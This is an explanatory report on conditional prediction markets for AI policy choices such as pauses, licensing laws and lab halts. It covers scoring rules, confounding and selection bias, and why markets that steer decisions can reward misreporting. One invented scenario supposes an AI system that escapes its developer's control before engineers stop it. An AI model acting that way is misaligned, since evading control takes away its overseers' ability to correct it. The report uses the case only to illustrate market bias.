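# What prediction markets conditional on AI policy choices measure: selection, confounding and randomized resolution

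## What a market conditional on an AI policy pays, and what its price means

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event. In a conditional prediction market, or conditional market, bets on that event stand only if a separate, stated condition occurs. Otherwise, all traders get their money back. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed such markets in the 1990s as a source of policy advice, since the condition can be a choice that somebody has yet to make. For example, traders in one market might bet on whether a major AI incident will occur if governments adopt a pause in AI development, while traders in a second bet on the same incident if governments do not. Because of the contract's terms, the gap between the two prices can be a badly wrong estimate of the pause's effect, even when every trader is well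 informed and honest. Many people would nonetheless read the gap as that effect.

### A contract that pays one dollar

An ordinary, unconditional contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the event has a 30% chance expects the contract to pay $0.30 on average. If she is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about her average gain, she buys at any price below $0.30 and sells at any price above it. The market price settles where supply meets demand, and most people read it as the crowd's probability for the event.

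On the evening of 5 November 2024, contracts on the US presidential election traded near 62 cents. News coverage often reports such a price as a 62% chance, which is accurate only if the market is well calibrated, meaning that contracts trading at 62 cents pay out about 62% of the time (Le 2026, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*). Le tested this on 353 million trades from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, and found that prices on political questions were too close to 50%. Le estimates that a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before its resolution had roughly an 83% chance of paying out. Sports contracts were better calibrated, but Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that on Kalshi even their prices match the true frequencies only in the middle of a contract's life and drift away from them as expiry approaches.

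So a price is a rough probability, and rougher for politics than for sport. A conditional market has the same errors, plus a separate problem that would remain even if every price were perfectly calibrated. To make that problem easier to see, this report assumes perfect calibration from here on.

### A bet that may be void

A contract on "major AI incident by 2030, if a pause is adopted" would have to define "major incident" and "pause", and set a deadline for adopting the pause. A trader who buys one contract at $0.20 faces three possible outcomes.

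| What happens | What she receives | Her gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | $0.20 (the bet is void) | $0 |
| A pause, and a major incident by 2030 | $1.00 | +$0.80 |
| A pause, and no major incident by 2030 | nothing | −$0.20 |

Write A for the adoption of the pause and Y for the incident. P(Y | A) is then the probability of an incident given that governments adopt a pause. At a price p, the trader's expected profit is

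P(A) × [P(Y | A) × (1 − p) − (1 − P(Y | A)) × p] = P(A) × [P(Y | A) − p].

The expression is zero when p equals P(Y | A), so that is her break-even price. It does not depend on how likely she thinks the pause is, as long as she gives it some chance. Suppose she puts P(Y | A) at 30% and buys a contract at 20 cents. She expects to earn 5 cents if she thinks a pause has a 50% chance, and 1 cent if she thinks it has a 10% chance. In both cases she would pay up to 30 cents. The price at which traders like her stop buying and selling is the conditional price, and people read it as P(Y | A).

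Because trades are refunded if the condition fails, the break-even price doesn't depend on how likely the condition is. The expected reward for getting the price right does. If a pause has a 1% chance, a trader who pays 20 cents for a contract she thinks is worth 30 cents if the pause happens expects to earn a tenth of a cent, and the exchange may hold her 20 cents for years before returning it. Markets on policies that nobody expects will therefore attract little careful trading.

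A trader can make the same bet without refunds by using assets that each pay $1 in just one of four states of the world. *Policy Markets*, Hanson's web page of April 1996, described four such assets for the re-election of President Clinton crossed with a war. For a pause and an AI incident, the assets would be "pause and incident", "pause and no incident", "no pause and incident" and "no pause and no incident". The first two held together pay $1 if there is a pause. Suppose this pair trades at 10 cents and "pause and incident" alone at 2 cents. The conditional price is the ratio of the two, 0.20, because P(Y | A) is by definition P(A and Y) divided by P(A). If there is a pause, a trader who swapped a fifth of a pair for one "pause and incident" asset gains 80 cents if there is an incident and loses 20 cents if there isn't. If there is no pause, both sides of her swap are worthless and she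 is where she started, as in the table, but she has tied up 2 cents instead of 20.

When no conditional market exists, observers sometimes infer conditional prices from ordinary ones. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) gives an example from the Democratic primary in Maine. After a new scandal, the market probability that the candidate Graham Platner would drop out rose in a day from 9% to 96%, and the probability that the Democrats would win the election rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing the 9-point rise in the Democrats' chances by the 0.87 rise in the dropout probability gives an estimate that Platner was lowering his party's chances by about 10 points. The post acknowledges that this assumes the scandal did not affect the general election in another way. It recommends trading the two conditional contracts directly, since their prices would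 be "exactly what a decision maker needs".

### What follows a choice and what the choice causes

That last claim is the contested one. Fires that draw six engines end with far more damage than fires that draw one, so a neighbour who counts six engines is right to expect heavy damage. But a fire chief would be wrong to conclude that sending fewer engines would save houses, because the size of the fire affects both how many engines come and how much burns. Statisticians use the word "confounder" for something that affects both whether somebody makes a choice and how the outcome turns out.

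The neighbour's number is P(damage | six engines). The chief needs P(damage | do(six engines)), the probability of damage if someone sent six engines whatever the size of the fire. In general, P(Y | do(A)) is the causal probability of Y, and a person choosing between A and its alternative wants to compare the causal probabilities of Y under each. The conditional and causal probabilities are equal when nothing that influences the outcome also influences the choice.

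Worlds where governments pause AI development are likely to differ from worlds where they don't in more than the pause itself. Governments might adopt a pause after a frightening near-miss, or because their intelligence agencies have learned something alarming, and those circumstances also affect how likely a major incident is. A trader betting on an incident conditional on a pause wins or loses money only if the pause happens, so if she is rational, she accounts for what led to the pause as well as its effects. Selection bias is the part of the gap between the prices conditional on a pause and on no pause that comes from these circumstances rather than the pause itself. It can make a pause look better or worse than it is, depending on why governments adopt it.

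Better-informed traders would not solve this problem. Even an ideally informed market would price the contract at exactly P(Y | A), because that is what the contract rewards. The contract on Platner has the same limit. Its price would estimate the probability of a Democratic win given that he leaves the race, and he is much more likely to leave if there is a scandal. A party leader thinking of pushing him out before any scandal broke would need the probability of a Democratic win if he were pushed out then.

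### Paying forecasters to be honest

A trade needs a buyer and a seller, and for a contract on an obscure AI regulation there may be neither. A sponsor who wants a forecast can instead pay a forecaster according to a scoring rule, a formula that sets her payment from the probability r she reports and what actually happens.

A badly chosen payment formula can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the sponsor pays $1 minus the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% expects $0.58 from reporting 0.30 and $0.70 from reporting 0, so she reports 0.

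Squaring the distance cures this. Under the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, the payment is

$1 − (r − y)².

The same forecaster, reporting her honest belief of 0.30, receives $0.51 if the event happens and $0.91 if it does not, an average of $0.79. If she reports 0.50 or 0.10 instead, her average falls to $0.75. For a belief q and a report r, the expected payment is 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)². She controls only the last term, so she maximizes her expected payment by reporting r = q. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that scores AI forecasting agents with this rule, states the same result in terms of a squared-error penalty, whose expected value has a unique minimum of q(1 − q) at the honest report.

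A payment formula is a proper scoring rule if a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting what she believes. It is strictly proper if she expects to earn less from any other report, as here. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the general concept to John McCarthy in 1956 and note that most recent authors write the rules as penalties, so that a lower score is better. The logarithmic rule, which is also strictly proper, scores the forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

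A scoring rule deals with one forecaster at a time. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) gets a single forecast from many people by having them report in turn. Anyone may replace the current report with a new one, and receives the new report's score minus the score of the report it replaced. This is a market scoring rule, and the current report serves as the market price.

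Suppose the price is 0.20, and a trader who thinks the event has a 30% chance moves it to 0.30. Under the quadratic rule, she gains 15 cents if the event happens ($0.51 minus $0.36) and loses 5 cents if it doesn't ($0.91 minus $0.96), so she expects to gain 1 cent. If she had moved the price further from 30%, she would have expected a loss. The sponsor takes the other side of the trade, so she doesn't need another trader to do so.

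The amount the sponsor can lose is also limited. When the payments to successive traders are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the score of the final report minus the score of the first. Suppose the price goes from 0.20 to 0.30, back to 0.25 and then to 0.40, and the event happens. The sponsor pays 28 cents in all, the same as if one person had moved the price from 0.20 to 0.40. With this rule and this starting price, the sponsor can never lose more than 64 cents, however many people trade. Multiplying every payment by a thousand raises that limit to $640 and strengthens the traders' incentives in proportion.

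In a conditional market, the sponsor pays these differences only if the condition occurs, and every trade is void otherwise. Hanson showed that in the logarithmic version, a bet on an incident given a pause leaves the market's probability of a pause unchanged. Traders who know about AI accidents can therefore correct the conditional price without moving the price of a pause, on which they have no opinion.

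The guarantee of honesty covers only risk-neutral traders and each report considered separately, because a trader who plans to return might first mislead the others and then profit by correcting them. It also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect which outcomes people get to observe, though a forecast meant to guide a decision may well do so.

### Advice and binding rules

Hanson dates the idea to the 1996 web page. In *My Best Idea* (2026), on his blog Overcoming Bias, he describes it as a combination of two older ideas, that speculative markets are good at pooling information and that information is valuable mainly when it informs a particular decision. The proposal took its standard form in his 1999 article "Decision Markets". In a talk that October, also called *Decision Markets* (1999), he used gun control as an example. He would split a dollar into assets that pay out according to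 whether gun control passes and whether crime falls, then compare the price of less crime given gun control with its price given no gun control. He also paired school vouchers with test scores, and the choice of a chief executive with the company's stock price. On one slide he warned of problems when the decision maker knows more than the traders, which he believes good design can avoid.

Hanson uses "decision market" for any market that estimates outcomes conditional on a decision. The term covers two quite different arrangements. One is an advisory market, which informs a decision maker who is free to ignore it. Open Philanthropy (2014), in notes on Hanson's ideas, describes an aid organization that opens a market on how much a water purification project would reduce deaths in a region. The organization compares the forecast with those for other projects competing for the same money, but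 its staff can still fund whichever project they like.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, define a decision market in the narrower sense as a set of conditional markets, one for each available action, and a rule that turns the final prices into a choice or a probability for each choice. In their example, a manager must hire one of two software developers and opens a market for each one on whether that developer would finish a project on time. If the prices close at 60% for the first developer and 80% for the second, and the rule is to take the higher, the manager hires the second and all bets on the first are void.

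Hanson soon came to call the narrower arrangement "futarchy" when scaled up to a state, as he recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, also on Overcoming Bias. *Futarchy* proposes, under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs", that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and speculators bet on that measure conditional on each proposed policy. A proposal becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would raise expected welfare. The line between the two arrangements can blur in practice. In the 1999 talk, Hanson hoped that the public would come to defer to such prices and that politicians would then have to defer to them in part. An advisory market would then be hard to ignore, even though it would not be binding.

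### A pause, a regulation, a lab's decision

In a pause, governments or companies agree to stop training AI systems above some level of capability. A pause would be rare, perhaps unique, and would involve many parties. It would probably be a response to a recent event. Nobody is likely to let a market decide whether to pause, so a market on a pause would be advisory.

A regulation might be a law requiring developers to get a licence before they release their most capable models. Legislatures vote in public, so the condition is easy to verify, but bills can change before they pass, so the contract has to specify which version counts. Lawmakers, like governments that impose a pause, respond to events and public alarm.

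A lab's decision, such as whether to release a model this month or hold it back for another round of safety tests, is smaller than an act of government and more like the manager's choice between two developers. A company makes such decisions often, and the few people who make them could in principle bind themselves to a rule. They also have the model's test results, which outside traders usually do not.

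## How the reasons for a policy enter the price

The circumstances that lead governments to adopt a policy can move its conditional price further than the policy's own effect does, and in the opposite direction.

### A pause that works and looks harmful

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the danger from AI becomes obvious in the next few years, perhaps because a system escapes its developer's control and engineers barely stop it. Call this state of the world D. Governments adopt a pause with probability 60% in D and 5% otherwise. In D, the risk of a catastrophe is 25% with a pause and 40% without one. Outside D, it is 3% with a pause and 5% without, so a pause lowers the risk in both cases. Traders know all of these numbers, but when they trade, nobody knows whether D will occur.

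The easiest way to find the prices is to count. Take 20,000 possible worlds in these proportions:

| | Worlds | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger plain, pause | 3,600 | 900 | 25% |
| Danger plain, no pause | 2,400 | 960 | 40% |
| Danger not plain, pause | 700 | 21 | 3% |
| Danger not plain, no pause | 13,300 | 665 | 5% |

Bets on a catastrophe given a pause stand in 4,300 of these worlds and pay out in 921, so well-informed traders price the contract at 21.4 cents. Bets on a catastrophe given no pause stand in 15,700 worlds and pay out in 1,625, so they price that contract at 10.4 cents. Anyone who reads the gap as the effect of the pause will conclude that pausing roughly doubles the risk.

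Suppose somebody imposes a pause in all 20,000 worlds, whatever the danger. Catastrophe then occurs in 1,500 of the 6,000 worlds in D and 420 of the other 14,000, for a risk of 9.6%. If somebody instead prevents a pause in every world, those counts rise to 2,400 and 700, for a risk of 15.5%. So a pause lowers the risk by 5.9 points, even though the price of catastrophe conditional on a pause is 11.1 points higher than the price conditional on no pause.

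The traders have made no mistake, but 84% of the worlds with a pause are in D, compared with 15% of the worlds without one. Comparing the contracts' prices therefore means comparing mostly frightening worlds with mostly calm ones.

### Splitting the gap

The gap of +11.1 points is the sum of the causal effect, −5.9, and selection bias, +17.0. The bias enters both prices. The price given a pause is 11.82 points above the corresponding causal probability, and the price given no pause is 5.15 points below its own. Write A for the pause and Y for the catastrophe. When D is the only confounder, the error in the first price is

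P(Y | A) − P(Y | do(A)) = [P(D | A) − P(D)] × [P(Y | A, D) − P(Y | A, not D)].

With the numbers above, that is (0.837 − 0.300) × (0.25 − 0.03), or 0.118. The first bracket measures how much news of a pause changes the probability that the danger is plain. The second measures how much more dangerous D is, even with a pause in place. The error is zero if either bracket is zero.

A much weaker link between danger and pausing than the one in the example would still reverse the sign of the apparent effect. If governments were no likelier to pause in D than outside it, the prices would be 9.6 and 15.5 cents, both correct. As the chance of a pause in D rises, with everything else fixed, the apparent benefit of pausing shrinks. The two prices are equal when that chance reaches about 13.5%, and above that the pause looks harmful. At that point governments are about 2.7 times as likely to pause when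 the danger is plain as when it isn't, compared with twelve times in the example.

The size of the bias also depends on which causal effect one wants to measure. The average effect of imposing a pause in every world is 5.9 points, and most of those worlds are fairly safe. In the worlds where governments do pause, the risk would have been 34.3% without the pause, and the pause lowers it by 12.9 points. The selection bias measured against that effect is 24.0 points. Neither effect can be calculated from the two market prices alone. The larger effect is relevant to a historian judging the pauses that governments chose, and the smaller one to a minister thinking of pausing now, before anyone knows whether D is coming.

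Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a population "emerges, disappears or reverses" when the population is divided into subgroups (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Simpson's Paradox*, 2021). The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed the do(A) notation, gives a medical example with 80 patients in his own *Simpson's Paradox* (2011). Of those who took a drug, 50% recovered, against 40% of those who didn't. But the patients who took the drug did worse both among men (60% against 70%) and among women (20% against 30%). Men recovered more often with or without the drug, and they were also more likely to take it. A doctor who learns only that a patient took the drug should raise her estimate of his recovery, because he is probably a man, but she shouldn't prescribe the drug.

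Pearl also proves that such a reversal cannot happen to causal probabilities. An action that raises the probability of an event in every subgroup raises it in the whole population, provided that the action doesn't change the sizes of the subgroups. A pause might change them. Suppose D meant that countries were developing AI in secret, and that a pause drove them to it. The table of 20,000 worlds could stay the same, but imposing a pause would now also cause the secrecy, so its true effect would be the full +11.1 points. The market would then be right, and comparing only worlds with the same D would give the wrong answer. Pearl makes the same point by relabelling his subgroups as levels of patients' blood pressure, which the drug itself changes. The combined figures are then the ones to use. Choosing between the combined and subgroup figures therefore requires knowing what causes what, which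 even a perfect set of probabilities can't settle.

### Sicker patients get more treatment

The pause example resembles a problem in medicine called confounding by indication. Doctors give strong treatments to the sickest patients, who die more often, so the treatments look dangerous. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*, measured how large this error can get by simulating studies of patients on ventilators. In one set of simulations, the treatment multiplied a patient's odds of death by 0.6. If the highest-risk patients were about twice as likely as the lowest-risk ones to receive it, a simple comparison gave an odds ratio of 1.0, as though the treatment had no effect. If they were between five and six times as likely, the ratio was 1.6, as though the treatment raised the odds of death.

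Sjoding and colleagues also simulated a treatment with no effect, adjusting for how ill each patient was with a mediocre measure of severity. About half of the studies with 1,000 patients reported statistically significant harm, even when the confounding was mild. With 10,000 patients, the share rose quickly towards 100% as the measure of severity got worse. Larger studies were more likely to report false harm because the extra data narrowed the error bars around a wrong estimate. More traders and more money would likewise make the price of a contract on a pause more precise without removing its bias.

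### An election example from 2015

LessWrong contributor Anders_H (2015) gave an early general statement of the problem in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. In the example, American voters fear a North Korean nuclear strike and open a market to find out whether Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would be the safer president. The world is in one of seven equally likely states. Kim Jong-un stays in power in four of them and loses it to a rebellion in three. North Korea strikes in two of the four states where he stays, whoever is president, and in none of the other five.

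Clinton wins in two states where Kim stays and one where he falls. Bush wins in two where Kim stays and two where he falls. There is a strike in one of Clinton's three states and one of Bush's four, so the conditional prices are 1/3 and 1/4. If someone simply installed either candidate, the risk would be 2/7. Voters who followed the market would elect Bush to lower the risk of a strike, even though electing him would not lower it.

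The example assumes that the president has no effect, so the whole gap is selection bias. Conditional prices therefore fail a test that Anders_H recommends, in the discussion under the post, for any method of estimating effects. The test is to assume that the choice makes no difference and check whether the method gives zero.

One commenter objected that Kim's fate can only influence the election if it is settled beforehand, and that once it is settled, the two prices agree, at 1/2 if he has survived and at 0 if he has fallen. Anders_H replied that people trade first, then the confounder becomes known, then the choice follows, and the outcome comes last. The bias affects prices before the confounder becomes known.

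The same is true of the pause. Once the danger is clear, the conditional prices move to 25 and 40 cents, and if it becomes clear that D isn't coming, they move to 3 and 5. Both pairs correctly show that a pause helps. The market is misleading only before either becomes clear, which is when a government that wanted to prepare for a crisis would consult it.

One could object that examples like this are contrived. Another LessWrong post, *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, observes that their confounders all come from outside the market, and that this has let Hanson accept the problem in principle while calling it rare in markets that control the decision. Hanson's reply doesn't apply to an AI pause, because no government has offered to let a market control one.

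### A useless law that looks protective

Selection bias can also make a policy look better than it is. Suppose traders think a country is equally likely to elect a capable government or a weak one (the numbers are again invented). A capable government passes a licensing law for AI developers with probability 60%, and a weak one with probability 10%. Whether or not the law passes, the risk of a major incident is 5% under a capable government, which hires good inspectors and reacts quickly to warnings, and 20% under a weak one.

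The conditional prices are then 7.1 cents with the law and 15.4 cents without it, so a law that does nothing appears to cut the risk by more than half. If the law instead added 2 percentage points to the risk under either government, the price given the law would be 9.1 cents, and the law would still appear to reduce the risk.

Studies of preventive drugs have a similar problem. They overestimate the benefit because people who take their pills faithfully tend to look after themselves in other ways, an error that *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* lists as "healthy user/adherer bias". The most striking evidence is that people who took a placebo more faithfully had lower rates of heart disease and death, according to earlier studies cited in *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes*. Researchers had proposed several reasons, including better general health and fewer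 risky habits, but nobody had shown how much each one mattered. So researchers can be confident that a bias exists without knowing its cause. Someone reading a market on a licensing law could easily be in the same position, but with no placebo version of the law to compare it with.

### What a halt reveals

In the pause example, traders eventually see the same information as the government. But outsiders may never directly see the information an AI lab has, and may learn of it only through the lab's actions.

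Suppose outsiders think a lab's new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The lab runs private tests, and based on the results it has a 90% chance of halting the project if the model is dangerous and a 5% chance if it is safe. A dangerous model carries a 50% risk of a serious incident if the project continues and a 30% risk if the lab halts it, because staff have already been using the model internally. A safe model carries a 2% risk either way. Traders will price an incident at 20.7 cents given a halt and 2.6 cents given none. Yet halting the project regardless of the test results would reduce the risk to 4.8%, from 6.8% if the project always continued.

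Waiting until the day before the decision doesn't help in this case, because the test results are still secret. When the lab announces a halt, traders infer that the results were bad, and the market's overall probability of an incident jumps from 5% to 20.7%. Newspapers might correctly report that the halt had alarmed traders, even though it lowered the risk of an incident.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, recently had an unusually good view of how much labs know that traders don't. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to the AI company's internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. The data included training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's performance. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most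 of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...".

The hidden data would have mattered to a trader. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from a single jump, the pace of progress hadn't changed. The unreleased models rule that story out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.)

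METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that even with access to it, researchers at both organizations were very uncertain. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If Anthropic were to halt a project next year, outsiders would learn something about both its data and how its leaders had interpreted them. The price of a contract conditional on the halt has to reflect both. The reason for the redactions also suggests that labs won't readily solve this problem by publishing more, because the information that traders lack is very valuable to competitors.

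Outsiders will also infer from a lab's decision to release a model that its tests found no problems, so release will look safer than it would if someone forced the lab to release whatever it had.

### Incidents that cause pauses

In all these cases, something else influences both the choice and the outcome, but the outcome can also bring about the choice. Take a contract on a major incident by 2030, conditional on governments adopting a pause by 2030. Suppose that a pause has no effect on the chance of an incident, which is 10%, and that governments pause with probability 50% if there has been an incident and 5% if there hasn't. The contract is then worth 53 cents given a pause and less than 6 cents given none. In nearly all cases with both an incident and a pause, the incident came first.

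The exchange could count only incidents that happen after a pause begins, so that earlier incidents aren't attributed to it. But a world without a pause has no date from which to start counting. If a pause that has no effect on risk begins halfway through the period, only half the period is left for an incident to count, and the pause will seem to halve the risk. The rule also fails to exclude an incident whose early stages prompted the pause. For example, thieves might steal a model in March, prompting governments to begin a pause in April, and then use the model in May.

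### Policies that arrive together

Governments also tend to adopt policies in bundles. One that is worried enough to pause AI development may also order labs to improve their security and tighten controls on chip exports. Suppose that a pause has no effect on the risk of an incident, while better security cuts it from 10% to 5%. If 80% of the governments that pause also order better security, and only 20% of the others do, the conditional prices will be 6 cents with a pause and 9 cents without one. The pause will appear to reduce the risk, although the whole difference comes from better security.

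Whether this counts as bias depends on how the bundle came about. If a pause leads to better security, for instance by giving labs time to install it, the improvement is an effect of the pause and belongs in the estimate. If the same alarm led to both policies, the improvement from better security should be left out. A contract can't easily separate these cases, because its only condition is that a pause happens.

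A "pause" could mean anything from a six-month voluntary halt at three companies to a treaty with inspectors. Unless the market's terms define it narrowly, the conditional price averages over the versions that traders think are likely to pass, weighted by how likely they think each is. The price is therefore not an estimate of what would happen under the particular draft an official is considering.

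### Which way the bias runs

The table lists some circumstances that could distort markets on each kind of choice. Nobody has measured how strong these influences are, so the last column gives only their likely direction. "Worse" means the choice looks less safe than it is.

| Choice | Circumstance that makes it more likely | Why the circumstance also affects the risk | How the choice looks |
|---|---|---|---|
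| Pause | A near-miss or an alarming intelligence report | The systems are more dangerous than people thought | Worse |
| Pause | Good relations between rival powers | They race less and share warnings | Better |
| Pause | A collapse in AI investment, which makes pausing cheap | Companies build fewer powerful systems anyway | Better |
| Regulation | A capable government | It handles other problems well too | Better |
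| Regulation | A recent accident or scandal | Developers have been careless | Worse |
| Regulation | Little resistance from industry | Companies already meet the standard | Better |
| Lab halts a project | Bad test results | The model is dangerous | Worse |
| Lab halts a project | Cautious managers | They take other precautions as well | Better |
| Lab halts a project | Disappointing capabilities | A weak model can do less damage | Better |

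Several of these reasons can operate at once. A pause might follow a frightening near-miss and also require two rival governments to trust each other, which would push the price in opposite directions. The biases might cancel, but nobody could tell that from the price. Marking down every market on a pause by a standard amount therefore isn't enough, because a reader who doesn't know the main reason for the pause may not know whether to correct the price up or down.

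### When the two probabilities agree

A conditional price equals the causal probability if, given everything traders already know, learning that the decision makers chose an option would tell them nothing more about how that option would turn out. If I stands for what traders know when they trade, the condition is

P(Y | A, I) = P(Y | do(A), I).

Hanson gives a similar condition in *Decision Selection Bias*. The conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision maker uses different information from what is in the prices. For them to differ, though, that information must also bear on the outcome. If a president decided whether to pause AI development by tossing a coin, the result would be information that traders lacked, but it would not bias the price.

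A market on a publicly debated bill might come close to meeting the condition the day before the vote, if the legislators have no relevant secrets and the remaining doubt is about something like which of them will be ill. A market that opens years before a possible pause doesn't meet it, because the events that would cause the pause haven't happened yet. A market on a decision by a lab with private test results doesn't meet it at any point before the announcement.

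## Why forecasts that steer a decision can pay for dishonesty: Othman and Sandholm

Confounding affects what a price means even when traders report what they believe, as they did in the examples so far. When somebody uses the prices to make a choice, a trader may also earn more by reporting something she doesn't believe. The choice determines which bets stand and which are void, so a trader who can sway it can also sway which of her own bets count.

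Confounding and the incentive to lie can each occur without the other. If governments completely ignored a market on an AI pause, its traders would have no reason to lie, but its price would still be confounded. Even without confounders, a minister who picks policies by price could still get prices distorted by dishonest trading.

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalized the second problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They analyzed a single expert and then a market, where the results are worse.

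### One expert and a minister who takes her advice

Suppose a minister wants AI developers to report serious incidents promptly, and can either fine companies that don't or send in auditors. (The setting is invented, but the probabilities in the two main examples below are Othman and Sandholm's.) He asks an expert how likely each policy is to succeed and adopts the one she rates more likely. This is called the max rule. Later he sees whether that policy worked and pays the expert by a formula he announced in advance. Nobody learns how the other policy would have done. The expert is risk-neutral and cares only about her payment.

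No formula can be strictly proper, which would be ideal because any false report would then cost her money. Suppose two experts both think fines have an 80% chance, but one thinks audits have a 30% chance and the other thinks 40%. The minister chooses fines whether he hears "80 and 30" or "80 and 40". Since the experts agree about fines, they agree on what each report would earn. If "80 and 30" earns more, the expert who believes 40% gains by lying, and if "80 and 40" earns more, the other one does. If both reports earn the same, neither expert loses anything by giving the other's report.

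The same argument applies to every deterministic decision rule, meaning one with no randomness, because the forecast for a rejected option can sometimes change without changing the decision. Only a rule that gives every option some chance of being chosen can avoid this problem.

A lie about a rejected policy does no harm if the minister still picks the right one, so he might accept a weaker guarantee. Under a "quasi-strictly proper" score, the expert never gains by lying, and she loses money if she misreports the chance of the policy he adopts. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) slightly adjusts Othman and Sandholm's definition to allow for ties. If both policies have a 50% chance, for example, the expert can report 40% for one of them without losing money, because the minister will adopt the other.

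### Why the usual scores reward bad advice

Even the weaker guarantee rules out the most familiar scoring rules. In Othman and Sandholm's first example, fines have a 50% chance of success and audits have a 25% chance. The expert is scored by a version of the logarithmic rule, which gives her 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

If she is honest, the minister chooses fines. She gave fines a 50% chance of success, so she scores 0.70 whether they succeed or fail. If she reports 20% for fines and tells the truth about audits, he chooses audits. She then scores 0.40 if they succeed and 0.88 if they fail. Failure is three times as likely, so her average is 0.756. She scores higher on average by steering the minister away from the better policy, even though her forecast for the policy he adopts is accurate.

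The logarithmic rule is symmetric, meaning it treats success and failure alike. An honest forecaster expects the same score for a policy with a 10% chance of success as for one with a 90% chance, and her expected score is lowest at 50%. So she wants the minister to adopt the policy whose result is easiest to predict, even if that policy will probably fail. The quadratic rule and every other symmetric strictly proper score have the same defect.

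The defect is harmless when every option is more likely than not to succeed, because the best option is then also the most predictable. If success means avoiding a catastrophe, and two policies have a 90% and an 85% chance of success, a single expert paid by a symmetric score has no reason to mislead the minister. She does have a reason to mislead him when he is choosing among options that will probably fail, such as some treaties.

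### Paying the expert for success

A score that works under the max rule has to pay an honest expert more when the adopted policy is more likely to succeed. Chen and Kash give Othman and Sandholm's solution as 2r − r² after a success and −r² after a failure, where r is the probability the expert reported for the adopted policy. Halving both payments leaves the incentives unchanged and makes the arithmetic easier:

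success: r − r²/2; failure: −r²/2.

If her true belief is q, she expects qr − r²/2. This is highest at r = q, where it equals q²/2, a quantity that rises with q. In the first example, she expects 12.5 cents if the minister adopts fines and at most 3.1 cents if he adopts audits. She therefore wants him to pick the better policy, and she wants to report its chance correctly. (The minister can add a fixed fee so that she never has to pay him.)

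*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, explains scores of this kind as a sale of shares in the decision maker's project. An expert who reports r is in effect buying r shares for a total of r²/2, and each share pays $1 if the policy succeeds. The marginal price per share starts at $0 and rises toward $1 as she buys, so she stops when it reaches her own probability of success. Her purchase reveals that probability, and owning shares gives her a reason to recommend the policy most likely to succeed.

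Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that when there are more than two possible outcomes, this method can reward the expert only for stating the decision maker's expected value from the recommended option, not for predicting anything else about its results. For example, if the minister also paid her for predicting how many incidents companies would report, she would again have a reason to recommend whichever policy made that number easiest to predict.

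Whether honesty earns the expert more also depends on the minister's decision rule. Suppose he will adopt fines only if they beat the current law by at least 10 points. The expert gives fines a 55% chance and the current law 50%, so an honest report leaves the law alone and earns her 12.5 cents on average. If she claims that the current law has only a 44% chance, he adopts fines and she expects 15.1 cents. Othman and Sandholm showed that a deterministic rule can have a quasi-strictly proper score only if every switch between options happens where their reported chances are equal. Margins are common in practice, and Hanson's futarchy has one, since a proposal becomes law only when prices clearly favour it. Chen and Kash later let the payment formula differ between options, which can accommodate a margin.

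The minister's choice between two options must also not depend on the forecast for a third. Suppose he prefers fines to audits, but switches to audits if the expert gives voluntary pledges more than a 30% chance. She can then pick between fines and audits by changing her forecast for pledges, which nobody will ever score. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) credits Othman and Sandholm with the result that any rule that violates the "independence of irrelevant alternatives" encourages misreporting.

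### Why the same score fails in a market

Suppose the minister replaces the expert with a decision market, turns the score that worked with the expert into a market scoring rule, and voids all bets on the rejected policy.

In Othman and Sandholm's second example, fines have an 80% chance and audits 75%. The market correctly prices fines at 80 cents but prices audits at only 20. The last trader before the close knows both true chances. If she honestly raises audits to 75 cents, the minister still adopts fines, her bet is void and she earns nothing. If she raises audits to 81 cents, he adopts audits.

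She has bought 0.61 of a share at prices rising from 20 to 81 cents. She expects to gain 15.1 cents on the part she bought below 75 cents and to lose 0.2 cents on the rest, for an expected profit of about 15 cents. The minister ends up with a policy that has a 75% chance of success instead of one with an 80% chance.

A lone expert wouldn't do this, because she receives the whole score, which averages 32 cents for fines and 28 for audits. A trader earns only the amount by which she improves on the previous price's score. The price for fines is already right, while the price for audits is far too low, so she wants the minister to choose audits, the policy whose price was most wrong.

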